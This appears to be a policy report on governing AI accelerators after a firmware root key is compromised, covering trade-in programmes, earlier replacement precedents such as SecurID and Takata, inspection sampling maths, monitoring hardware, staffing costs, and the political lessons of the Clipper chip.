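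High cash offers invite fraud. Owners could hand in dead chips and keep the working ones, or smugglers could import old chips to collect the payment. The authority would have to test every chip, match its identity number against the manufacturer's records and watch it being destroyed. It would also have to decide whether to pay people who had obtained their chips illegally. Paying them would bring in some of the most dangerous chips, but it would encourage more smuggling.

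Because of adverse selection, a high completion rate can hide a failure. If owners returned 97% of a million chips, the remaining 30,000 would be enough for some frontier training runs, and most would belong to the owners with the strongest reasons to cheat. The programme would still keep the 970,000 returned chips off the second-hand market, and anyone found with an old chip after the deadline would have to explain why they had it. A trade-in is therefore far more useful to an authority that can also inspect for old chips.

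### Five earlier replacement programmes

Other industries have had to replace security devices or dangerous parts that customers already had. These products all cost less than an accelerator, but their owners faced similar choices.

| Programme | Scale | Money | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA SecurID tokens, from 2011 | About 40 million tokens in use | $66 million charge for the breach | No overall figure |
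| DirecTV smart cards, early 2000s | Around 11 million subscribers | Low cost per card | Practically all paying subscribers |
| Estonian identity cards, 2017–18 | About 750,000 cards | State claimed €152 million, settled for €2.2 million | About two thirds in seven months |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in the US, from 2020 | Smaller network operators | $1.9 billion at first, against approved costs of $4.98 billion | Only a small minority of operators by late 2024 |
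| Takata airbags in the US, mainly from 2015 | About 67 million inflators | Many billions, mostly paid by carmakers | Well over four fifths by the mid-2020s |

The SecurID case is the closest precedent for a stolen root key. The security company RSA sold small tokens that displayed changing login codes, generated from a secret number stored in each token. In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen information about the product. It did not offer replacements widely until June, after someone had used that information in an attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It gave priority to customers protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, and offered many consumer-facing businesses, such as banks, extra monitoring instead. The $66 million charge, which also covered monitoring, comes to less than two dollars per token in use, so RSA probably replaced only some of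 them. The tokens expired after a few years, which limited how long any that were not replaced remained a risk.

RSA's customers had good reason to ask for new tokens, because they were the intruders' potential victims. Honest accelerator owners who fear hostile firmware are in the same position. Pay television customers were not in that position, because a broken smart card let its owner watch for free. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American satellite company DirecTV sent out a signal that disabled about 100,000 pirated cards. Over the next few years it posted new cards to its subscribers and stopped broadcasting the signals that the older cards could decode. Pirates could not avoid the change, because their cards were useless without new programmes. DirecTV overcame adverse selection with the same advantage that film studios had, a steady supply of something that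 owners wanted. It had to replace its cards again when pirates broke later ones.

Estonia's case shows how much faster a repair can be when a device can change its keys, which an accelerator with one fused key can't do. In late August 2017 researchers warned the government that a flaw in the chips on its identity cards might let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. Within two months Estonians could update their cards online, which replaced the weak keys with ones from a different algorithm. On 3 November the government suspended the certificates of the affected cards so nobody could use an old key for banking or official business. By the deadline at the end of March 2018, people had updated nearly half a million cards. Many of the others belonged to people who rarely used them electronically.

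A funding shortfall delayed the American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress ordered the removal in March 2020 for national security reasons and later provided $1.9 billion to reimburse smaller operators. Their approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could pay only about 40% of each claim. Many operators stopped or delayed the work, even though they were legal businesses under American jurisdiction and intended to comply. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after the original law. An authority that orders the replacement of AI chips before securing the money should expect similar delays, during which every unreplaced chip remains ungoverned.

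Takata's airbag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at occupants, and they killed more than two dozen people in the United States. The recall had a determined regulator and free repairs, and refusing one could be fatal, but manufacturers could not make replacement parts fast enough. From 2015 the regulator therefore set priorities by risk, starting with older cars in hot, humid places. Some early replacements were new inflators of the same basic design, which later had to be replaced again. An authority would repeat that mistake if it handed out new chips whose key came from the same insecure vault.

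Takata agreed in 2017 to pay $1 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, including $850 million for carmakers, and filed for bankruptcy the same year. The carmakers paid most of the remaining cost. Years later, millions of its defective airbag inflators were still on the road, many in old cars that had changed hands several times and whose owners were hard to trace. Carmakers sent repeated letters and even had people knock on doors. The drivers who never responded gained nothing from keeping a defective airbag, so some holdouts in an accelerator replacement programme will probably also be owners who never heard about it or could not spare the time. Reminders, free installation and replacing chips before the old ones are switched off can get those owners to take part. The few who want an ungoverned chip will ignore the letters too, and it takes a visit to tell the two groups apart.

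## Inspections and checks that do not rely on the chip

Fallback verification means checks on chips and data centers that remain valid even if the chips' own reports are false. Inspectors can examine servers in person, and electricity meters, satellite photographs and whistleblowers can also provide evidence that does not depend on what the chips report.

Once the reports from a generation of chips are worthless, these checks have to establish how many of the chips exist, where they are, whether they are running, and what they are computing. Counting the chips takes only a short visit and a list, but finding out what they are computing requires far more access.

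| Check | What it helps establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory by serial number | How many chips there are, and where | Chips that never got onto the list |
| Seals and cameras | Whether chips have stayed where inspectors counted them | Changes that leave the hardware untouched |
| Power and heat measurement | Whether chips are running, and roughly how hard | The purpose of the work, and small amounts of extra work |
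| Recording of network traffic | What groups of chips are computing | Traffic the recorder can't see or decrypt |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether declared work really took place | Work nobody declared |
| Satellites, utility records and trade data | Where undeclared sites may be | Small sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any of the four, unpredictably | Violations by a small, loyal group |

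### Counting the chips and keeping the count valid

An inventory starts from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers for every chip that carries the compromised key. Owners declare which of those chips they hold, and inspectors visit and compare the labels on the hardware with the declaration. Inspectors should not accept identity numbers that the chips send over a network, because altered firmware might send false ones. When an owner scraps a chip, somebody has to witness it and cross the chip off the list.

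Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Few companies make AI chips, while developers are learning to spread one training run over many ordinary-looking sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

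The list's accuracy depends on the sales records used to compile it. Nvidia's chief executive could not or would not tell senators in December how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of smuggling. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argues that investigators will have to work through Nvidia and all its customers to learn how many chips reached which data centers. After a compromise, an owner who wants to keep ungoverned chips also has a reason not to declare them, so an authority should compile its list beforehand.

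Seals and cameras keep the count valid between visits. A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a server, though it does not prevent them from doing so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use, built to reveal interference and checked on site. Data centers already have security cameras, so their operators are familiar with the idea. Repairs are the main difficulty, because accelerators break often and technicians have to open servers to replace them. Either a camera records each repair or the owner leaves failed chips in place until the next visit.

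A label can also end up on the wrong chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by its physical traits instead of a stored key, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If that works at scale, inspectors could confirm that the chip in front of them is the one they counted last year. They would have to control the measurements themselves, since the chip's firmware might falsify them.

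### How large a sample has to be

Inspectors cannot examine millions of chips at every visit, but they can learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the list are missing or run altered firmware. One chip drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*. If the draws are independent, all *n* chips in a sample are sound with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is

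1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> must be no more than 0.05, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

With one chip in a hundred affected, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 chips are enough.

| Fraction affected | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

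The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the site. At a site with 1,000 chips, 258 are enough instead of 299, because each chip drawn noticeably changes the mix of those left. At a site with 10,000 chips, 294 are needed.

The quality of the examination matters more. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, *f* in the formula halves and the sample has to double, to 598. A missing chip is easy to recognise, but finding altered firmware takes longer because an inspector has to read the memory on the board with separate equipment.

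The formula gives a surprisingly small sample size for a whole generation of chips. If 10,000 chips out of 5 million are altered, *f* is 0.2%, and a random sample of 1,497 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the generation were spread evenly over 200 sites, inspectors would have to visit practically all of them to check a random sample. Checking the same number of chips at a few convenient sites would not give the same assurance, because a violator probably keeps altered chips together. If all the altered chips are at one of the 200 sites, inspectors who visit 20 sites have only a one-in-ten chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they check at each.

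### Why announced visits break the formula

The calculation assumes that *f* is the same during the inspection as on any other day. An owner who knows the date can put things right beforehand. If the owner corrects a share *e* of the affected chips before the inspectors arrive, the chance of finding one falls to

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *e*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If *f* is 1% and the owner corrects nine tenths of the problem, the chance that the sample of 299 finds anything falls from 95% to 26%. If the owner corrects everything, the chance is zero for a sample of any size. An owner who knows in advance which chips the inspectors will examine has the same advantage, so inspectors should draw the serial numbers after they arrive.

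Inspecting on a regular timetable is nearly as bad as announcing each visit, because the owner can predict the dates. If visits instead come at random, averaging *k* a year, the chance of at least one during a violation lasting *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A three-month training run has a 63% chance of coinciding with a visit if there are four a year on average, and a 95% chance if there are twelve. To find such a run with confidence, inspectors therefore need to make random visits about once a month on average.

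The Chip Security Act, which Congress will probably pass this month, does not require any of this. Its audit option, as Rehman quotes it, consists of "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user’s approved destination". Rehman objects that "periodic" does not imply random or short-notice visits, without which an owner can move things before the auditors come. The Commerce Department could still add surprise visits when it writes the rules. The bill also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. An inventory after a compromise would naturally start from that record.

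Under the bill, companies would do most of the work of proving that chips have not been diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents audits as an option for data centers with no outside connection. Companies would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so an audit that failed to confirm this could at least start an investigation.

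### Whether the chips are running, and on what

Inspectors could find every chip present and every seal intact even if those chips had been used for a forbidden training run. To rule one out, they also need to know what the chips were used for between visits.

Power is the easiest thing to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip including cooling and other equipment. A sealed meter on the supply shows whether the chips are idle, and measuring the heat leaving the building provides a second check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes comparing the measurements with what the owner says the chips were doing. Hidden work would make the declared jobs look unusually slow or raise power use above what those jobs need.

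Measurements of a site's power consumption have a margin of error, which grows with the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error equals the power used by 5,000 chips. Metering each chip would reduce the error but require making and installing millions of devices. Metering each rack would be cheaper but less exact.

Network traffic reveals more about the content of the work. A recorder on the cables can log a random sample of the data passing between chips to compare with the declared job. Capturing all of that data would require redesigning the fastest links, which are proprietary and sometimes in the same package as the accelerator. Recorders farther from the chips capture less, and they also need the decryption key if the traffic is encrypted.

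Verifiers can also test the owner's declarations directly. The owner logs each job's code, data and intermediate results, and verifiers rerun randomly chosen segments on trusted machines. If the results approximately match, the declared work probably happened. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the segments are false, rerunning 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that a false segment fails when rerun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a dishonest developer might produce records that pass without having done the work, and lists better tests as an open research problem.

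The verifier must supply the trusted machines and guard them against tampering, while the owner must control what information leaves the room. Chips that accept the stolen key would be a poor choice for these machines unless the verifier had kept them under guard throughout. The verifier could ask the owner to convert the code to run on a different kind of chip.

Scher and Thiergart combine these checks in what they call compute accounting. The owner shows that verified jobs used nearly all the available chip-hours, leaving too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 95%, the remaining 360,000 equal 500 chips running all month, which is tolerable. For a chip generation of 5 million, the same 5% would be 250,000 chips, more than enough to train a leading model. *Verifying International Agreements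 on AI* concedes that these outside measurements are suited to cases where sizeable errors are acceptable. These measurements will work best in the first years of an agreement, before better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

Another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals does not require inspectors to know the owner's code. Inspectors would allow groups of, say, 128 chips to exchange data freely among themselves but restrict each group's connection to the outside. The restricted connection could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in a big training run. This would serve the same purpose as the firmware limits on connecting chips, but with cables and switches that an inspector can examine. Each group could still train something on its own.

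### Devices added to existing servers

Inspectors who cannot always be present could leave equipment behind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG that puts each accelerator in a secure enclosure with a second, openly designed computer called a guarantee processor. The processor monitors what the accelerator does and signs claims about it. It can combine reports from thousands of chips into a single statement, such as that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, without disclosing anything else.

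Building this into new accelerators would take years and do nothing for an ungoverned generation. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider versions that technicians could fit to servers already in use:

- A separate device could measure power from outside, as an existing prototype does.
- A card in a spare expansion slot could read the accelerator's memory directly. Nvidia supports this kind of access for other companies' devices, though its confidential computing mode currently blocks it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the data on its way to the card.
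- A new management controller, the small computer that looks after a server, could take on the guarantee processor's work.
- A modified network card could inspect data as it leaves for other machines, and hold it back if the rules forbid it.

The network card is the most promising of these after a compromise. Any device that requests information from the accelerator may receive false data from altered firmware, but a card that all traffic must pass through can work without relying on what happens inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think outside companies might be able to build one without the chipmaker's help.

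Devices added after the compromise could also restore some enforcement. An enclosure that disables the accelerator when forced open, combined with a network card that cuts the connection when a licence expires, would come close to replacing the licence check that the compromise destroyed. But added hardware is easier to detach than hardware inside the chip, and the owner has to let technicians in to install it. The devices would also have their own signing keys, which the authority should be able to replace and should store well away from the vault that failed.

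Petrie and Aarne suggest a design goal for flexHEG of adding no more than 1 or 2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, or about 5% where a regulation requires it. Adding 5% to the cost of a $44,000 B200 would come to $2.2 billion for a million chips, compared with about $50 billion to scrap and replace them. Nobody has yet shown that a secure version is possible at that price. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one form of the device could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. If work began only after a compromise, much of the most dangerous period would be over before the first units arrived, so governments that want this option have to fund its development in advance.

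### Looking for sites that nobody declared

All the checks so far apply to chips whose location inspectors know. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

Large data centers are easy to spot from above because of their cooling equipment. A facility for 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have any. A program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four of the smaller ones. Below that size, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and they use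 about as much electricity as other mid-sized businesses, of which there are millions. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Those results are for owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think verifiers can fully rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger would be difficult to keep secret. They use production figures to put a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to a company, and much of the rest is probably traceable with more work. That would leave on the order of a million whose owners are unknown.

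Trade records narrow the search, as they did when Juniewicz compared Malaysian and Chinese figures for the same server shipments. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) mapped routes for restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and the owners behind a $4.6 billion importer. American authorities have also put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reuters, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

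Employees may be the best source of information about violations. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model lists 529 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting those who build and maintain the data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends programmes that give such employees regular private meetings with verifiers, anonymity and rewards for reporting a violation. Such programmes need no new technology and could begin at short notice. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks a small team and watches it closely. AI systems also now do a growing part of the work that used to require so many people.

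### What a compromise does to CSET's recommendation

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison so far of ways to locate exported chips. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timing-based location checks pass. Inspections by post, inspections by video and inventory software fall short, mainly on security. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) views video more favourably, as a cheap supplement, but agrees that owners can stage it, perhaps with AI-generated footage.

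CSET prefers the timing checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and one researcher told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. They describe the cost of the timing checks as feasible but non-trivial. An earlier IAPS study estimated that a software version would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years, which now looks optimistic for a system that covers every exporter. CSET also stresses that location checks have significant shortcomings and mostly produce leads. It wants a certified third party to run the servers and a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be.

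This ranking depends on the chips' answers being genuine. Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem for location checks is protecting each chip's private key. If firmware can access that key, a stolen firmware-signing key would let owners fake the locations of a whole generation of chips at once. A timing check that returns false answers detects nothing, however cheap it is, but inspections would still work as well as before at the same cost. Regulators who follow CSET's advice to keep a small corps of inspectors for follow-up visits would then need a much larger one at short notice.

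### How many inspectors one generation would need

The American government has very few people overseas to carry out inspections. BIS checks what happens to exported goods through visits before it grants a licence and after shipment. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG) calls these visits end-use checks. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that it had 25 by the time of its fiscal 2027 budget request and was asking for 40 more. These officers monitor every controlled product, not only chips. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) notes that one officer often covers several countries and that dozens of countries have none.

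No published study gives the number of inspectors needed per chip, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose an ungoverned generation has 5 million chips, with 4 million at 200 large sites and the other million at 2,000 small ones. Suppose also that each inspector works 200 days a year and each visit takes three days, including travel and writing the report.

| Task | Assumption | Inspector-days | Inspectors |
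|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every chip once | A pair checks the labels on 800 chips a day | 12,500 | 63, in the first year only |
| Random visits to large sites | Twelve a year on average, four people | 28,800 a year | 144 |
| Random visits to small sites | One a year on average, two people | 12,000 a year | 60 |

This comes to 267 inspectors in the first year and 204 after that. With an equal number of analysts, interpreters and managers, the authority would employ about 530 people in the first year and about 410 after that. The 2027 request was for $151.9 million for 290 agents and the 40 officers, or about $460,000 a person. At that rate, inspections would cost around $250 million in the first year and $190 million, or $38 a chip, in each later year. That is a lot compared with the $450 million BIS requested for everything it does. But four years of inspections would cost about $800 million,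 while scrapping and replacing 5 million chips could cost $250 billion.

The estimate is most sensitive to the small sites. Visiting those monthly as well would take 720 inspectors instead of 60. An authority could reduce the number of inspectors by requiring owners to move ungoverned chips into fewer, larger buildings, which Scher and Thiergart also favour because it makes monitoring easier. It could also exempt the smallest owners, but a violator might then spread chips among them.

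Hiring takes time, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% at BIS. Avellar suggests that the bureau accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies, though that warning is about sellers policing their own customers. Auditors would be more trustworthy if the authority assigned them to sites and the owners could not dismiss them. Most large sites are in the United States, beyond the reach of export law, so Congress would have to give someone the right to enter them.

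### Detection without a switch

A licence check stops a chip automatically, but an inspector's report has no effect until someone acts on it. By then, a training run of a few months may have finished, leaving its owner with a model that nobody can take back. Detection deters nobody without an effective response, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how to respond to a detected violation.

However, inspectors who already have access can do more than report. If an owner has gathered its chips into monitored buildings, the operator can cut their power from a single point, and meters and cameras can confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when other monitoring leaves doubts. Limits on the connections between groups of chips prevent a large run from starting. If a company breaks the rules, a court can order it to stop, and its electricity supplier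 or bank can help enforce the order. None of this works against a government that expels the inspectors, although the expulsion would itself be a warning. The closer the government already was to the limit, the less time that warning gives.

### Getting in

A rival state may never admit inspectors. It has no duty to do so if it bought the chips without conditions, and it may suspect that inspectors would look for more than the chips' serial numbers. Other states can still monitor it without its permission, using satellites, trade data and intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods can show broadly what another state is doing, including its investments in chips and power, but reveal little about what the chips compute.

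States can agree beforehand that refusing an inspection counts as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that nuclear inspectors already presume the worst when a state does not cooperate. Under such a rule, the state that wants secrecy bears the consequences of it. The rule works only if other states are willing to act on a refusal, and a state with many legitimate secrets may refuse while otherwise complying. Mutual inspection makes refusal harder to justify, since each state accepts the same inspections it asks of the other.

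### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Companies guard their training methods closely, and a data center may also hold customers' records or military work. Inspectors could take information home, and a recorder on the network would be a good place to hide a spying device. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements.

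The objection is much stronger against some checks than others. Reading labels, checking seals and metering a building's power reveal how many chips a company has and how busy they are. Competitors would like to know this but can often guess it. The serious secrets are in the code, data and models. To protect those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes simple recorders whose design both sides have examined and which can transmit only limited information, along with trusted machines whose output the owner monitors. An owner's staff can also accompany inspectors everywhere, as host governments do in nuclear arms control.

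Most of the equipment that would protect secrets during deeper checks has not been built. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart note that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An authority that lost a root key before the equipment was ready would therefore have to ask owners to reveal more than they would need to later. Many owners would agree to a count and a sealed meter, but far fewer would let a foreign government's inspectors repeat their training runs. As a result, for the first few years inspectors would know much more about where the ungoverned chips were than about how they were being used.

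## Whether one compromise would discredit hardware-enabled governance

Inspectors can take over from a failed licence check only if governments still pay for them and owners or host states let them in. A compromised root key could weaken support both for inspections and for building governance functions into the next generation of chips.

Such a loss of confidence could take three forms. Engineers could conclude that the method cannot work. Legislators and the public could stop supporting it. Foreign buyers or treaty partners could stop trusting the chips or the authority that holds the key.

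One group can lose confidence in a security scheme while others keep theirs. Security researchers had given up on HDCP by 2010, yet companies kept taking licences for it. Legislators might abandon a regime over a leak that engineers consider minor, such as the loss of a key used for one small batch of chips. A foreign government might refuse governed chips because a rival once stole a key, even if engineers and legislators at home were satisfied with its replacement.

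Foreign buyers and treaty partners also have nearly opposite worries. Buyers fear that a foreign authority could use a working control to switch off their chips, while treaty partners fear that the control will fail and let a rival cheat. A leaked firmware-signing key would let buyers escape that authority but expose them to hostile firmware, and it would confirm the treaty partners' fear.

### The argument that one leak is enough

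The argument that a single compromise would end the approach has three premises:

1. People will treat one failure as proof about every control of this kind, not just about the key or company that failed.
2. The approach depends on trust, which is quick to lose and slow to rebuild.
3. Powerful opponents are ready to exploit the failure.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from an American encryption chip of the 1990s.

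### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to give the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. It used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that two chips had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, before they could communicate. The LEAF contained the key to the conversation, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government kept a copy of the second key, so an agent with a warrant could record a call and decrypt it.

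The receiving chip would not work without a valid LEAF, but it tested validity with a checksum only 16 bits long. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random LEAFs until one passed. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so this took about that many attempts on average, or roughly 40 minutes on the card Blaze tested. The user could then communicate using the NSA's cipher, with a LEAF that was useless to the police.

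Blaze's method let users who made the effort escape the government's control while the product kept working. It did not help strangers listen to anyone's calls. A stolen root key would do much the same for the owner of an accelerator.

How much the flaw mattered in practice was debatable. The card was a Tessera, meant for email and stored files, and AT&T insisted that a Clipper user could not access the LEAF in the same way, according to a press account archived by EFF. Few people would wait 40 minutes for the search to finish before making a phone call. NIST (1994) replied that the government's basic design objective "was met" and that the scheme was voluntary. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search from 40 minutes to about five years, but only on new chips, because the hardware performed the check.

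Clipper was already struggling to find customers. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the chips cost $16 to $26 each and were hardly adopted outside a few niche products from AT&T and others. The article describes the project as essentially dead once Blaze's paper appeared, although the government did not end it until 1996. Blaze's paper probably hastened an end that was already likely, because privacy groups had opposed Clipper from the start and anyone who wanted encryption without a government key could get free software.

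The government kept promoting other forms of key escrow for several years, with little success. Three decades later, opponents of almost any government control in a chip still bring up Clipper. The first premise is therefore plausible as a description of politics.

### What engineers would learn from one failure

The first premise is much weaker as an engineering claim. Engineers already know that fused keys can leak, because Boot Guard keys have leaked repeatedly, and PC makers still sign their firmware. From another leak, engineers would mostly learn how well one authority had guarded one key.

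Suppose engineers are 90% confident that an authority is careful. They think a careless authority has a 50% chance of losing its key while the chips are useful, and a careful one has a smaller chance *c*. After a compromise, their confidence that the authority was careful should fall to

0.9*c* / (0.9*c* + 0.1 × 0.5)

| Chance that a careful authority loses its key | Confidence that it was careful, after a loss |
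|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 78% |

Losing one key destroys most of the authority's credibility if it has convinced everyone that a careful guardian almost never loses one, but not if people accepted a one-in-five risk of loss from the start. Fewer governments would have adopted the scheme on those terms, though.

The cause of the compromise also affects what engineers should conclude. Theft from a badly protected server is a reason to store keys differently, while a broken signature algorithm is a reason to replace it or to require signatures from two algorithms. Engineers would have good reason to reject fused root keys only if careful authorities kept losing control of them under different designs.

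Something similar happened to Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the agency could predict its output. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had changed a constant in Dual EC to exploit the same weakness. By then NIST had withdrawn Dual EC but kept the other generators in the same standard. The episode supports the fear that outsiders will take over a government's secret access, but engineers rejected only the generator with the weakness.

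### Objections made before any key has leaked

China's government did not need a compromise to raise doubts about Nvidia's chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed functions for tracking the company's chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator demanded documents, and Nvidia denied the accusation. According to CPO Magazine, no public evidence supported the accusation.

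In August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, used *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* to respond to China and to Congress, where the Chip Security Act was pending. He argued that such controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and he cited Clipper as a warning. He accepted optional software that the user controls, but called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

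That phrase describes a compromised root key well, and permanence is the strongest part of Reber's case. But Nvidia's chips already rely on signed firmware, and a leak of its signing key would endanger customers even if no government had ever asked for a governance function. Critics might still blame governance. Reber also contrasted kill switches with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that industry and governments worked together to fix. That example counts against the first premise, because Spectre exploited a way of speeding up processors that almost every manufacturer used, and they kept using it after reducing the danger.

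The American chip industry has raised the second premise, about trust. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips, which it said could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* likewise argues that a tracking mandate would give the impression of growing American government control and so raise doubts about the technology's security and privacy. On this view, a mandate would reduce trust even if nobody ever compromised the mechanism.

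The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn the location of chips in government and military use. Buyers in the United States and allied countries use the same chips, so a compromise could turn some of the regime's own sponsors against it.

Supporters reject the comparison with Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that Clipper needed new hardware, gave the government access to private communications, and was a classified programme with a secret algorithm. A timing-based location check could be added through a software update and would not inspect what a chip is computing. Companies would run the check themselves and report to the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Fund also quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring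 a kill switch.

The Fund dismisses doubts about feasibility by quoting Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had gone further in private. According to Newsroom America, he said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. But the company now has a tool that estimates where its chips are, so the supporters have the stronger case on feasibility.

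Even if the check is feasible, it may not survive a stolen key. The Fund's replies would also do little to defend operating licences, because a chip that stops when its licence runs out has what Nvidia calls a kill switch, even if the owner knows about it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster originally wanted to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* avoided kill switches and left performance throttling to a feasibility study. If Foster introduces a licensing bill in the new year, opponents can quote the assurances supporters gave about this one.

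### Opponents who changed their minds

The third premise assumes that the opponents will still be opposed when a key is lost. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that in the spring of 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. By December 2026 he had acknowledged the smuggling to senators. Nvidia's position on tracking had also changed. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) described the company's location software as optional to install, but Nvidia is now making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), described the wider programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

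Other companies had already broken with the Semiconductor Industry Association. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes a letter in which a group of them told congressional leaders that verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. A company that supports tracking for these reasons may well turn against it if a compromise leads governments to stop approving exports. Or it may defend tracking more strongly, to protect a market that depends on it.

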